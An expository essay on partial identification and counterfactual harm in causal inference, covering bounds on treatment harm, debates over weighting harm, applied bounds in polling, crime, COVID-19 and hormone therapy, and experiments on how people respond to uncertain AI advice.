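| Sicker people seek treatment | 45% | 75% | 20 to 33% | 0 to 13% |

In the first row, takers and non-takers recover at the same rates as the two trial groups, so the records add no information. In the second, 78% of people recover when they choose for themselves, compared with 70% if everyone took the treatment, so at least 8% must have recovered because they avoided it. In the third, the treatment can help only people who took it and recovered (18% of the population) or who went without it and stayed ill (15%). At most 33% can therefore be helped, which means at most 13% can be harmed.

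Hidden confounding, which caused the problems in earlier sections, is useful here, as Dawid and Senn explain. An analyst can combine a trial with records from the same population to calculate the missing averages a and b. In the second row, the trial's 50% recovery without treatment must equal 0.4a + 0.6 × 0.70, so a is 20%, and the same reasoning puts b at about 57%. The analyst can then calculate the Fréchet bounds separately for takers and non-takers and average them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds that partial knowledge of the causal graph can tighten the bounds further.

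The method requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn consider very implausible. They cite an arthritis trial that tested the drug lumiracoxib in two nearly identical parts. Yet patients who took the drug in one part had different outcomes from those who took it in the other.

### Bounds within groups of similar people

Recorded characteristics help too. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives sharp bounds on the share harmed for data without hidden confounding. For each group of people with the same characteristics, the calculation is:

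- lower bound: recovery without treatment minus recovery with it, or zero if that is negative
- upper bound: recovery without treatment or failure to recover with it, whichever is smaller

Averaging the groups' bounds gives the bounds for the population. Suppose that in the ideal trial the treatment works much better for the younger half.

| | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without | Share harmed |
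|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 96% | 50% | 0 to 4% |
| Older half | 44% | 50% | 6 to 50% |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 3 to 27% |

We now know that the treatment harms someone, which we could not tell from the overall figures. Grouping people by more characteristics could narrow the range further, but Kallus proves that we can determine the exact share harmed from the data only if, in almost every group, one of the options leads to the same outcome for everyone.

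The clinic would do best to treat only the younger half, and 73% of people would then recover. Even under this policy, between 0% and 24% of people might receive the option that fails them when the other would have worked. Kallus shows that zero is always possible for the policy with the best average outcomes.

### A drug on which the two sides disagree

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that decisions should take account of individual benefits and harms. In its invented example of a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive in both groups.

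Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers so that the bounds collapse to single values. For men the reasoning is:

1. Men who took the drug and survived are 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). That already equals the share who would survive if every man took it, so no man who avoided the drug would have survived with it.
2. Men who avoided the drug and survived are 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). That equals the share who would survive if no man took it, so no man who took it would have survived without it.
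3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men, would kill 21%, and makes no difference to the other 30%.

The same steps show that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, whereas a man faces a real decision.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a decision needs only the probability of each outcome under each action, and a man's chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without. They consider a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the chance of benefit must be at least three times the chance of harm. The drug has a 49% chance of benefiting a man and a 21% chance of harming him, which is less than three to one. The doctor therefore withholds it, and 21 of every 100 men survive instead of 49.

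The disagreement depends entirely on the weight given to harm. Suppose each person harmed counts w times as much as each person helped. Because the share helped equals the average effect plus the share harmed, the net value of treating everyone is

share helped − w × share harmed = average effect − (w − 1) × share harmed

If w is 1, the share harmed drops out of the calculation and a trial is enough to decide. The share harmed matters only to someone who thinks a death caused by the drug is worse than a death the drug could have prevented. For the men in the example, a weight of 2 still favours the drug, but a weight of 3 does not.

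Mueller and Pearl's best argument concerns the search for a marker that identifies the 21% of men whom the drug would kill. With such a marker, doctors could give the drug only to the other men, and 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. The trial alone cannot show whether such a marker would save 21% of men or none. Dawid and Senn point out that doctors already have a good marker here, because they can ask each man whether he wants the drug. Men who want the drug never survive without it, and men who don't want it never survive with it. If doctors follow each man's preference, 70% survive, without any need to give extra weight to harm. Both sides can therefore use the combined data, and they disagree only about what to do when nobody knows the patient's preference.

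Another of Mueller and Pearl's arguments is weaker. They imagine a drug that relieves pain and has no average effect on survival, and say that patients would fear it more if it saved 10% of people and killed another 10% than if it affected no one's survival. But in either case, a patient deciding in advance has the same 10% chance of dying whether or not they take the drug.

### Objections to counting individual harm

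*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "harm". Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with the treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient receives a treatment whose expected outcome, given what is known about patients like them, is worse than the alternative's. A trial can reveal interventionist harm but generally not counterfactual harm. In Mueller and Pearl's example, giving the drug to every man causes counterfactual harm to 21% of them and interventionist harm to none.

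Sarvet and Stensrud promote neither approach, but they note that a policy designed to limit counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. They add that patients can almost never find out whether the treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check whether such a policy achieves its goal. Dawid and Senn question whether the counterfactual outcome even exists. If recovery depends partly on chance events after treatment, there may be no fact about what would have happened otherwise.

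These objections are strongest for someone choosing a treatment in advance. When the question is about the past, people want to know the counterfactual. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a painkiller. In a trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it. Among people who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of takers and 2.8% of non-takers died. The non-takers who died make up 1.4% of the whole population, which matches the trial's death rate without the drug, so they account for everyone who would have died if nobody had taken it. Every taker who died, including the man in the lawsuit, would therefore have lived without the drug. The usual calculation from the trial alone would have put the probability that the drug killed him at 12.5%.

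Another objection is that weighting harm leads to absurd choices. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil compare a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the two guns' outcomes are independent, and the rule gives half as much weight to cases where the person would survive only with the safer gun as to cases where they would survive only with the more dangerous one. The safer gun then scores ½ × 6/42 = 3/42 and the more dangerous gun scores 5/42, so following the rule means choosing the more dangerous gun.

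Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in other settings. Suppose that cash bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably release people without cash bail. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, provided that the preferences are over whole sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur.

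*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) warns that comparing options two at a time can still go wrong. Suppose three equally common types of patient would live 1, 2 and 3 years on drug A, 2, 3 and 1 years on drug B, and 3, 1 and 2 years on drug C. Switching from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A harms only a third of patients, while each reverse switch harms the other two thirds. A doctor who always prefers the switch that harms fewer people would therefore never settle on a drug.

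Koch and colleagues' defence shows that concern for individual harm can be coherent, but not that data can guide decisions based on it. They report an earlier result that the expected value of a counterfactual utility is guaranteed to be identifiable only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, any such utility ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. So when concern for individual harm changes a choice between two options in a way no ordinary utility could, the choice generally depends on something the data cannot determine.

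### Counterfactual harm as a goal for AI systems

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a definition of harm for AI systems to use. It compares the person's actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = Σ P(y\* under the default, given what happened) × max[0, U(default, y\*) − U(action, y)]

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* runs over the possible outcomes under the default, and U measures how well off the person is. Because of the maximum, only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. When the outcome is survival or death, expected harm is the share of people who would die with the treatment and survive without it.

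In one example from Richens and colleagues, half of patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. The first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated. To make a system prefer the first, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the system's ordinary score, where λ measures how strongly the system avoids harm. This corresponds to w = 1 + λ in the earlier formula.

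They also prove that a score based only on actions and outcomes cannot replace this calculation. Under mild conditions, for any such score, some change in the environment will lead the system to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. The proof constructs two worlds that have identical outcome statistics but differ in which action is more harmful. The score ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one. A harm-averse system could not distinguish the two worlds from any amount of outcome data either, so it would need a causal model from another source.

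Richens and colleagues use trial data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole to model how symptoms respond to dose. When λ, the weight given to avoiding harm, is set to 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Reducing the dose can cut expected harm by 90% while lowering the average benefit by only 2%. These harm figures depend on the assumption that a patient's random variation would have been the same at every dose, which the trial cannot confirm.

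The definition is easier to apply when someone can recover the counterfactual outcome. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. An assistant that maximizes only expected return multiplies her stake by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A harm-averse assistant may instead make a trade that is certain to add $10. If the assistant's trades are too small to move prices, Alice can see afterwards what her original investment would have earned.

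### When the harm is only bounded

If the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm. This guarantees that the system never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows, but it can mean giving up a large benefit. In the ideal trial, where 70% of people recover with treatment and 50% without it, the treatment could harm up to 30%. With λ = 1, treating everyone scores 70 − 30 = 40, compared with 50 for treating no one, so the system withholds the treatment. If the treatment harms nobody, 20% of people stay ill who would have recovered with it.

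Other rules give different answers from the same bounds. Treating everyone scores between 40 and 70, and treating no one scores exactly 50, so maximin withholds the treatment. Minimax regret treats everyone if the clinic cannot split the population, and two-thirds of people if it can. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, use a minimax rule that minimises the largest possible loss compared with an alternative policy. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing among such rules is one more subjective decision, and that people who consider only the outcomes under each option do not face it once a trial has identified those outcomes.

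Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, reaches a similar conclusion about individual advice more generally, that a decision rule can be best only by a particular criterion. Cui also describes a paradox in which an analysis that allows for hidden confounding can give the right answer for a whole population and the wrong one for a subgroup. For example, if the bounds for older patients run from −20 to +10 points and the true effect is +5, a rule that follows the midpoint (−5) would deny them a treatment that helps. More personal advice is therefore not necessarily better when the bounds for each group are wide.

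The recommendation depends on the default action as much as on the bounds. Since the default causes no harm by definition, using the upper bound always penalises the alternatives. Suppose the treatment in the ideal trial is already standard care and the clinic is considering stopping it. Stopping would harm everyone the treatment helps, between 20% and 50% of people. With the same λ and trial, the system now recommends treating everyone.

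## Bounds applied to real decisions

The clinic in the running example is invented, but researchers have also calculated bounds for real questions that voters, legislators and health officials were debating, usually after someone else had published a single estimate.

### A poll that one voter in 74 answered

The *New York Times* and Siena College polled registered voters from 28 June to 2 July 2024, just after President Biden performed badly in a televised debate. Democrats were arguing over whether to keep him as their candidate. Of the 1,532 people who answered, 49% favoured Donald Trump and 41% favoured Biden. Among those who favoured one of the two, Trump had 54.4%, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points.

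The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and under 1.4% responded. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) write Trump's support in the whole electorate as 0.0136 × 0.544 + 0.9864 × q, where 0.544 is his support among respondents and q is his support among people who would not answer. They calculate that if q could be anything, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%.

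They propose that pollsters report a total margin of error, which is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error and so covers both sampling error and bias. The estimate that minimizes it is close to the midpoint of the bounds.

| Assumption about voters who did not answer | Trump's share, ignoring sampling error | Estimate and total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 to 99.4% | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
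| Between 30% and 70% of them favour Trump | 30 to 70% | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| They favour Trump less than respondents do, by at most 10 points | 44.5 to 54.4% | 49.5% ± 5.1 |
| They are just like respondents | 54.4% | 54.4% ± 1.3 |

The last row uses the root mean squared error of 1.3 instead of the conventional 95% margin of 2.5, which is about twice as large. Comparing 2.5 with 49.3 would make the contrast look smaller than it is.

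Pollsters usually weight their respondents to match the population by age, sex, education and other traits. Weighting removes the bias only if respondents and non-respondents within each group have the same preferences, and it does not narrow the bounds without some knowledge of the non-respondents. Outside knowledge can also suffer from non-response. The 30-to-70% assumption in the table draws on a survey in which about a third of voters identified with each party, but that survey had a response rate of only 4%.

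The widest range is too pessimistic in practice. Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 late state-level polls with election results from 1998 to 2014 and found a typical error of about 3.5 points, roughly twice what sampling alone would produce. Given that record, an error of 4.4 points, enough to erase Trump's majority in the 2024 poll, would not be unusual, but an error of 40 points would be extraordinary. Dominitz and Manski reply that past errors are a guide only if the conditions behind them persist. Nobody could check this poll against an election result, because Biden left the race on 21 July.

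### The death penalty and murder

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States might have saved about eight lives. Later studies disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In one case, a seemingly trivial change to a published model moved the estimate from eighteen lives saved per execution to eighteen lives lost.

In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2011), a draft of an article published in 2013, Manski and Pepper used a simple data set to show how this can happen. No state could apply the death penalty in 1975 because of a Supreme Court decision. By 1977, after another decision, 32 states, with 70% of the population, had death penalty laws.

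| Murders per 100,000 people | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a death penalty law in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States without one | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Three standard methods give different estimates of the laws' effect. Comparing the two groups of states in 1977 gives an increase of 2.8 murders per 100,000, which is correct if states adopted the laws as if at random. Comparing the adopting states before and after gives a decrease of 0.6, which is correct if nothing else affecting murder changed. Subtracting the other states' change from the adopting states' change (difference-in-differences) gives an increase of 0.5, which is correct if both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. To apply the last two estimates to the whole country, an analyst must also assume that the laws would have had the same effect in the states that did not adopt them.

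Manski and Pepper began with the much weaker assumption that the missing averages lay between 0 and 35, because murder rates in individual states ranged from 0.8 to 32.8 in these two years. They then added further assumptions.

| Assumptions | Effect of the laws on murders per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Missing averages lie between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| Also, the average effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
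| Also, both groups of states would have followed the same trend | −1.9 to +8.3 |
| Instead of a shared trend, no national trend at all | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| No national trend, and missing averages between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

Every interval includes zero, so determining whether the laws increased or reduced murder requires an assumption about how the national murder rate would have changed without them. Under the 0-to-35 limits and a constant effect, anyone who thinks the rate would have fallen by 3 or more per 100,000 must conclude that the laws increased murder, while anyone who thinks it would have risen by 8 or more must conclude that they reduced it.

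These intervals also show that one added assumption can reverse a decision rule's recommendation. Suppose a legislature cared only about murders and used minimax regret to choose between a law everywhere and a law nowhere. It would choose the law if the midpoint of the bounds was negative. The midpoint in the first row is −2.3, which favours the law. The assumption added in the second row moves the midpoint to +2.8, which opposes it. The first midpoint also depends on a ceiling of 35 that the analysts chose as reasonable. A real legislature would also weigh wrongful executions and the morality of punishment.

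### Right-to-carry gun laws

The same disagreement arose over laws that entitle most adults to carry a concealed handgun. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard reported that such laws reduced violent crime. A National Research Council panel reviewed county data for 1977 to 2000, and 15 of its 16 academic members essentially concluded that the research could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime, according to *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* (2014). Many later studies, using data that cover more years, have found that the laws increase violent crime.

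In *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime*, Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2016) systematically varied the modelling assumptions. Their estimates changed substantially with each type of assumption they varied, and they advised caution about basing policy on any one model.

In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) compared Virginia, which adopted a right-to-carry law in 1995, with Maryland and Illinois. They used bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how much crime rates could differ between places and over time, instead of searching for a single correct model. Under the assumptions they thought worth considering, the laws increased some crimes, decreased others, and had effects that changed over time on the rest.

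That answer is less satisfying than "more guns, less crime" or its opposite, and it concerns only one state's law. But because the limit is stated, critics can dispute it, for instance by pointing to a year when Virginia and Maryland drifted further apart than it allows.

The courts later settled much of the policy question on constitutional grounds. In 2022, as a Manhattan Institute brief recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects the right to carry a gun in public. States may still set objective conditions for a permit, but whatever the effect on crime, they can no longer require applicants to show a special need.

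### Infections in the first weeks of COVID-19

By 6 April 2020, Italy had tested about 1.2% of its population for the coronavirus, and 18.4% of those tests were positive. Officials therefore knew of infections in about 0.2% of Italians, and 12.5% of the people with confirmed infections had died. The 0.2% and 12.5% figures were misleading because most infected people had never been tested.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, combined the test counts with four assumptions:

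- Every positive result was correct.
- Between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong.
- Untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most places reserved tests for people with symptoms or known contacts.
- The share of people who had ever been infected could not fall over time.

The upper limit for 6 April is then roughly what the infection rate among tested people would be if 40% of the negative results were wrong. For Illinois, that is 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805, or 51.7%.

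| Place | Tested | Tests positive | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1 to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8 to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3 to 51.0% |

Dividing Italy's deaths by these infection rates gave a fatality rate between 0.1% and 8.6%. The bounds therefore showed that the 12.5% figure overstated the risk of death for an infected person up to that date. However, they assume that the records counted deaths correctly, and they exclude later deaths among people already infected.

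Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, accepted the approach but objected to the assumption about negative results. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit on the infection rate cannot drop below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. The assumption can also imply implausibly inaccurate tests. If 10% of results are positive, for example, the tests detected only 22 to 53% of infections among the people tested.

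Stoye instead assumed that tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, a range with support in the medical literature. If tested people were at least as likely to be infected as others, the upper limit on the infection rate is the share of positive tests divided by 0.7. For 6 April this comes to about 28% in Illinois, 58% in New York and 26% in Italy. The change mattered to the public argument at the time over whether the virus was about as deadly as influenza. Manski and Molinari's lower limit on Italy's fatality rate, about 0.05% before rounding, was low enough to allow this, but Stoye's bounds had ruled it out by mid-April.

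A national antibody survey later that year found that about 2.5% of Italians had been infected. That figure is inside both sets of bounds but far from the middle of either. The confirmed count had been too low by a factor of about ten, and the midpoint of Manski and Molinari's bounds, 26%, was too high by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because some people caught the virus after 6 April. Choosing the midpoint limits the worst possible error, but an advisor who presented it as the most likely value would have misled people.

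Illinois, New York and Italy ordered their residents to stay at home in March, before Manski and Molinari's first draft of 13 April, so the bounds could not have influenced those orders. Nobody knows whether earlier bounds would have led to better orders. The polling, death penalty and gun law studies show how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions, but they also don't show whether bounds improve decisions, because they did not follow anyone who used the bounds to decide. Manski treats how real planners cope with uncertainty as a separate empirical question that still needs investigation.

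### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Sometimes a trial measures an average effect that doctors had previously inferred from observation. The best-known case is hormone therapy after menopause. By the 1990s many doctors were recommending it partly to protect women's hearts, based largely on observational research.

The Nurses' Health Study was the most influential source. In 2000 its researchers reported on 70,533 women followed for up to 20 years. Women currently taking hormones had major coronary events at 0.61 times the rate of women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). The researchers had adjusted for age, smoking, weight and other known risks.

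The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall harms, including breast cancer, outweighed the benefits. The rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high with hormones as with the placebo, or 1.24 times in the final analysis a year later. The increase was only about 7 cases a year per 10,000 women, but doctors had expected a substantial decrease. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, found no clear effect on heart disease.

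One explanation for the gap is hidden confounding. Women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and more careful about their health, and adjusting for recorded characteristics may not have removed these differences. Posthuma, Westendorp and Vandenbroucke had warned of this in 1994, noting that hormone users in observational studies also had lower rates of cancer, which nobody expected hormones to prevent.

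Timing is another explanation. In the trial, the extra risk was greatest in the first year. The Nurses' Health Study compared current users with women who had never used hormones, and many of the current users had been taking them for years, so the study could easily miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the study's data as if it came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who did not. The rate ratio was 1.42 over the first two years and 0.96 over the whole period. Both confidence intervals included 1, but the large apparent benefit had disappeared.

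The two studies also covered different women. Most of the nurses had started hormones near menopause, whereas women in the trial were 63 on average. If the effect depends on age or on time since menopause, each study's findings could be partly right for the women it covered. Researchers still debate how much this matters.

A sensitivity analysis would probably have made an advisor more confident in the advice instead of warning doctors. The E-value did not exist in 2000, but we can calculate it now. A ratio of 0.61 is equivalent to 1.64 in the other direction, which gives an E-value of 2.66, or 2.17 at the confidence limit. To explain the ratio of 0.61, an unrecorded disadvantage that doubled the risk of heart disease would have had to be about 4.5 times as common among women who did not take hormones, which might have seemed unlikely in a group made up entirely of nurses.

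The calculation would have missed much of the problem, because an E-value accounts only for hidden confounding. That value would have been 2.66 no matter how many early heart attacks the comparison left out. No-assumption bounds never rule out harm, so they could not have singled out this treatment either. More useful warnings came from specific evidence, such as the cancer finding or a smaller 1998 trial in which hormones did not prevent further heart attacks in women who already had heart disease.

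American prescriptions for hormone therapy fell by about a third within a year of the 2002 result. It is harder to establish whether women were better off overall, because hormones also relieve menopausal symptoms and prevent fractures, and some younger women who stopped or never started might have benefited from them.

### How often observational studies and trials agree

Hormone therapy is famous for the large gap between its observational and randomized results, so it is a poor guide to how often such gaps occur. In 2014 Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues published a Cochrane review that pooled earlier comparisons of observational studies and randomized trials across many medical questions. On average the estimates differed by about 8%, which is small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring about systematic bias across medicine as a whole, but less so about any single study, because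 large errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

In a more direct test in 2023, Shirley Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using insurance records, imitating each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed. The correlation between the trial results and theirs was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. They divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, but it fits the hormone case, where imitating the trial more closely removed most of the disagreement.

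These were drug questions for which both a trial and suitable records existed. An advisor could reasonably use the results to judge how large hidden bias tends to be in a similar drug study, and so set the limit for a sensitivity analysis instead of guessing it. The results help much less with the death penalty or gun laws, where no trial has ever measured the bias.

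## How people respond to uncertain advice: experiments

An advisor can calculate the right bounds and still mislead a patient who ignores the range or takes its midpoint as the answer. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people react to uncertain figures and, more recently, to uncertain advice from AI. Nearly all of these experiments involve uncertainty that a larger sample or a quick search could remove, so they provide only indirect evidence about cases like the running example.

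### Ranges and words around published figures

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance.

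The table pools the four online experiments. It gives effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Compared with the figure alone | Range with a central estimate | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
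| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The verbal statement was also less informative than the range, since it gave little idea of how large the error might be. The second experiment therefore varied the size of the uncertainty, using ranges half or twice the original width and phrases from "slightly" to "a lot" higher or lower. Verbal statements still reduced trust more than ranges did. But people rated the figure as about equally uncertain regardless of the size of the uncertainty, perhaps because they had no context for judging whether a range was wide. This is a bad sign for bounds, because their width is a large part of the information they give. A patient might not see much difference between a range of +14 to +26 points, which reflects sampling error alone, and one of −42 to +58.

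The third experiment compared eight formats for reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 after the central estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving only the range did (d of about 0.35). The data provide no central estimate for an identified set, so an advisor who added one to keep people's trust would restore the false precision that the bounds were meant to remove. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers think the figure was less certain.

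The last experiment used a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw that the new figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but trust in it did not detectably change. The researchers did not ask whether readers had noticed that the range included the previous month's 3.8%, which meant unemployment might not have risen at all.

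*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to COVID-19 statistics in several countries, with 10,519 people in the first study. Numeric ranges again slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in the source. The effects of verbal statements of uncertainty varied between countries.

These findings should reassure statisticians who fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility. They are less useful for judging advice, because trusting a number is not always desirable. For example, a patient who hears "+20 points" and then learns that the treatment might do harm should trust the 20 less.

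### Which part of a range people believe

Values near the middle of a range are more plausible than values at the ends when the range reflects ordinary sampling error, but not when it gives the bounds on a causal effect. In the Italian infection data, the midpoint was about ten times too high.

In 2015 Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues published three studies of how people interpret numerical ranges. Some readers thought the middle values were most likely, others thought all values were equally likely, and some even favoured the ends. People who were better with numbers were more likely to favour the middle, as were people who saw a best estimate alongside the range. More numerate readers could therefore be the most likely to misread bounds that give no reason to favour the middle.

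Readers may also favour the part of the range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing views on climate change or gun laws affected which values in a range they thought likely. A patient who hopes the treatment works could read −8 to +39 points as good news, and a sceptic could read it as a warning.

In 2011 Paul Han and colleagues gave 240 adults a hypothetical personal risk of bowel cancer, either as a single number or as a range. The range worried people more, especially when it appeared as text instead of a picture. But the range was a confidence interval, which a larger study would narrow.

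### When AI offers an answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI advice changes people's willingness to admit that they don't know an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

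In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. When people were not paid for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Payments helped only a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before each question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without payments. Under the same payments, people without AI declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when people saw the advice without asking for it.

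Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to the AI cannot explain the effect, because its advice was usually wrong. But people who expected the AI to be right, as it often is on other questions, had a good reason to answer. The experiments are better evidence of how readily people give an available answer instead of saying "I don't know" than of irrationality. An AI system that told patients "+20 points" might well have the same effect, and patients could never check that answer the way one can check an answer about a film by watching it.

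Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs when they do not know how reliable a recommendation is, in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. The 377 American participants each completed up to 160 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. About half the participants received details of the AI's accuracy.

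On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. Under Bayes's rule, a recommendation of fixed reliability should move people most when they are unsure and least when they are nearly certain. Participants instead moved most when they had been nearly certain of the opposite. When the AI recommended "Over 21", people who already put the probability of that answer above about 62% did not move on average. The same broad pattern appeared whether or not participants knew the AI's accuracy, although only 47% of individuals showed a clear cut-off like this.

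One model that fits these data well assumes that people treat the recommendation as a condition to satisfy. Someone who already thinks "over 21" is likely meets the condition and has no reason to change their view. If patients interpret "the treatment probably helps" in the same way, doubters will become more hopeful and believers will stay as they are, however strong the evidence is.

### Whether hedges help people tell right from wrong

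A hedge such as "I'm not sure" can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both effects. In the experiment, 210 people reviewed recorded puzzle games in which an AI model, GPT-4.1, picked pieces according to a human partner's instructions. The model picked the right piece about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the model's messages and decided whether to accept each move.

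| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Also a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| The original message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

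Hedges worked very well when the researchers, who knew the answers, put them only on wrong moves, which no real advisor can do. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were close to random. Of the 42 moves they flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% of all moves that were wrong. Acceptance of the right moves they flagged fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues say that such hedges can do more harm than good, though the difference from the description alone was not statistically significant.

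Models' ordinary hedges are not much better at marking wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, but three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge.

Even badly placed hedges can help if people are able to check the answer. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some also saw answers from an AI system that was right half the time, and in two of these groups a random half of the answers were hedged. People who saw AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% for those whose hedges began "I'm not sure, but" and 74% for people who had no AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that hedges did not improve accuracy, but its figures contradict that.

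Random hedges couldn't indicate which answers were wrong, so the benefit probably came from people checking the answers themselves. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In the same group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, hedging would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

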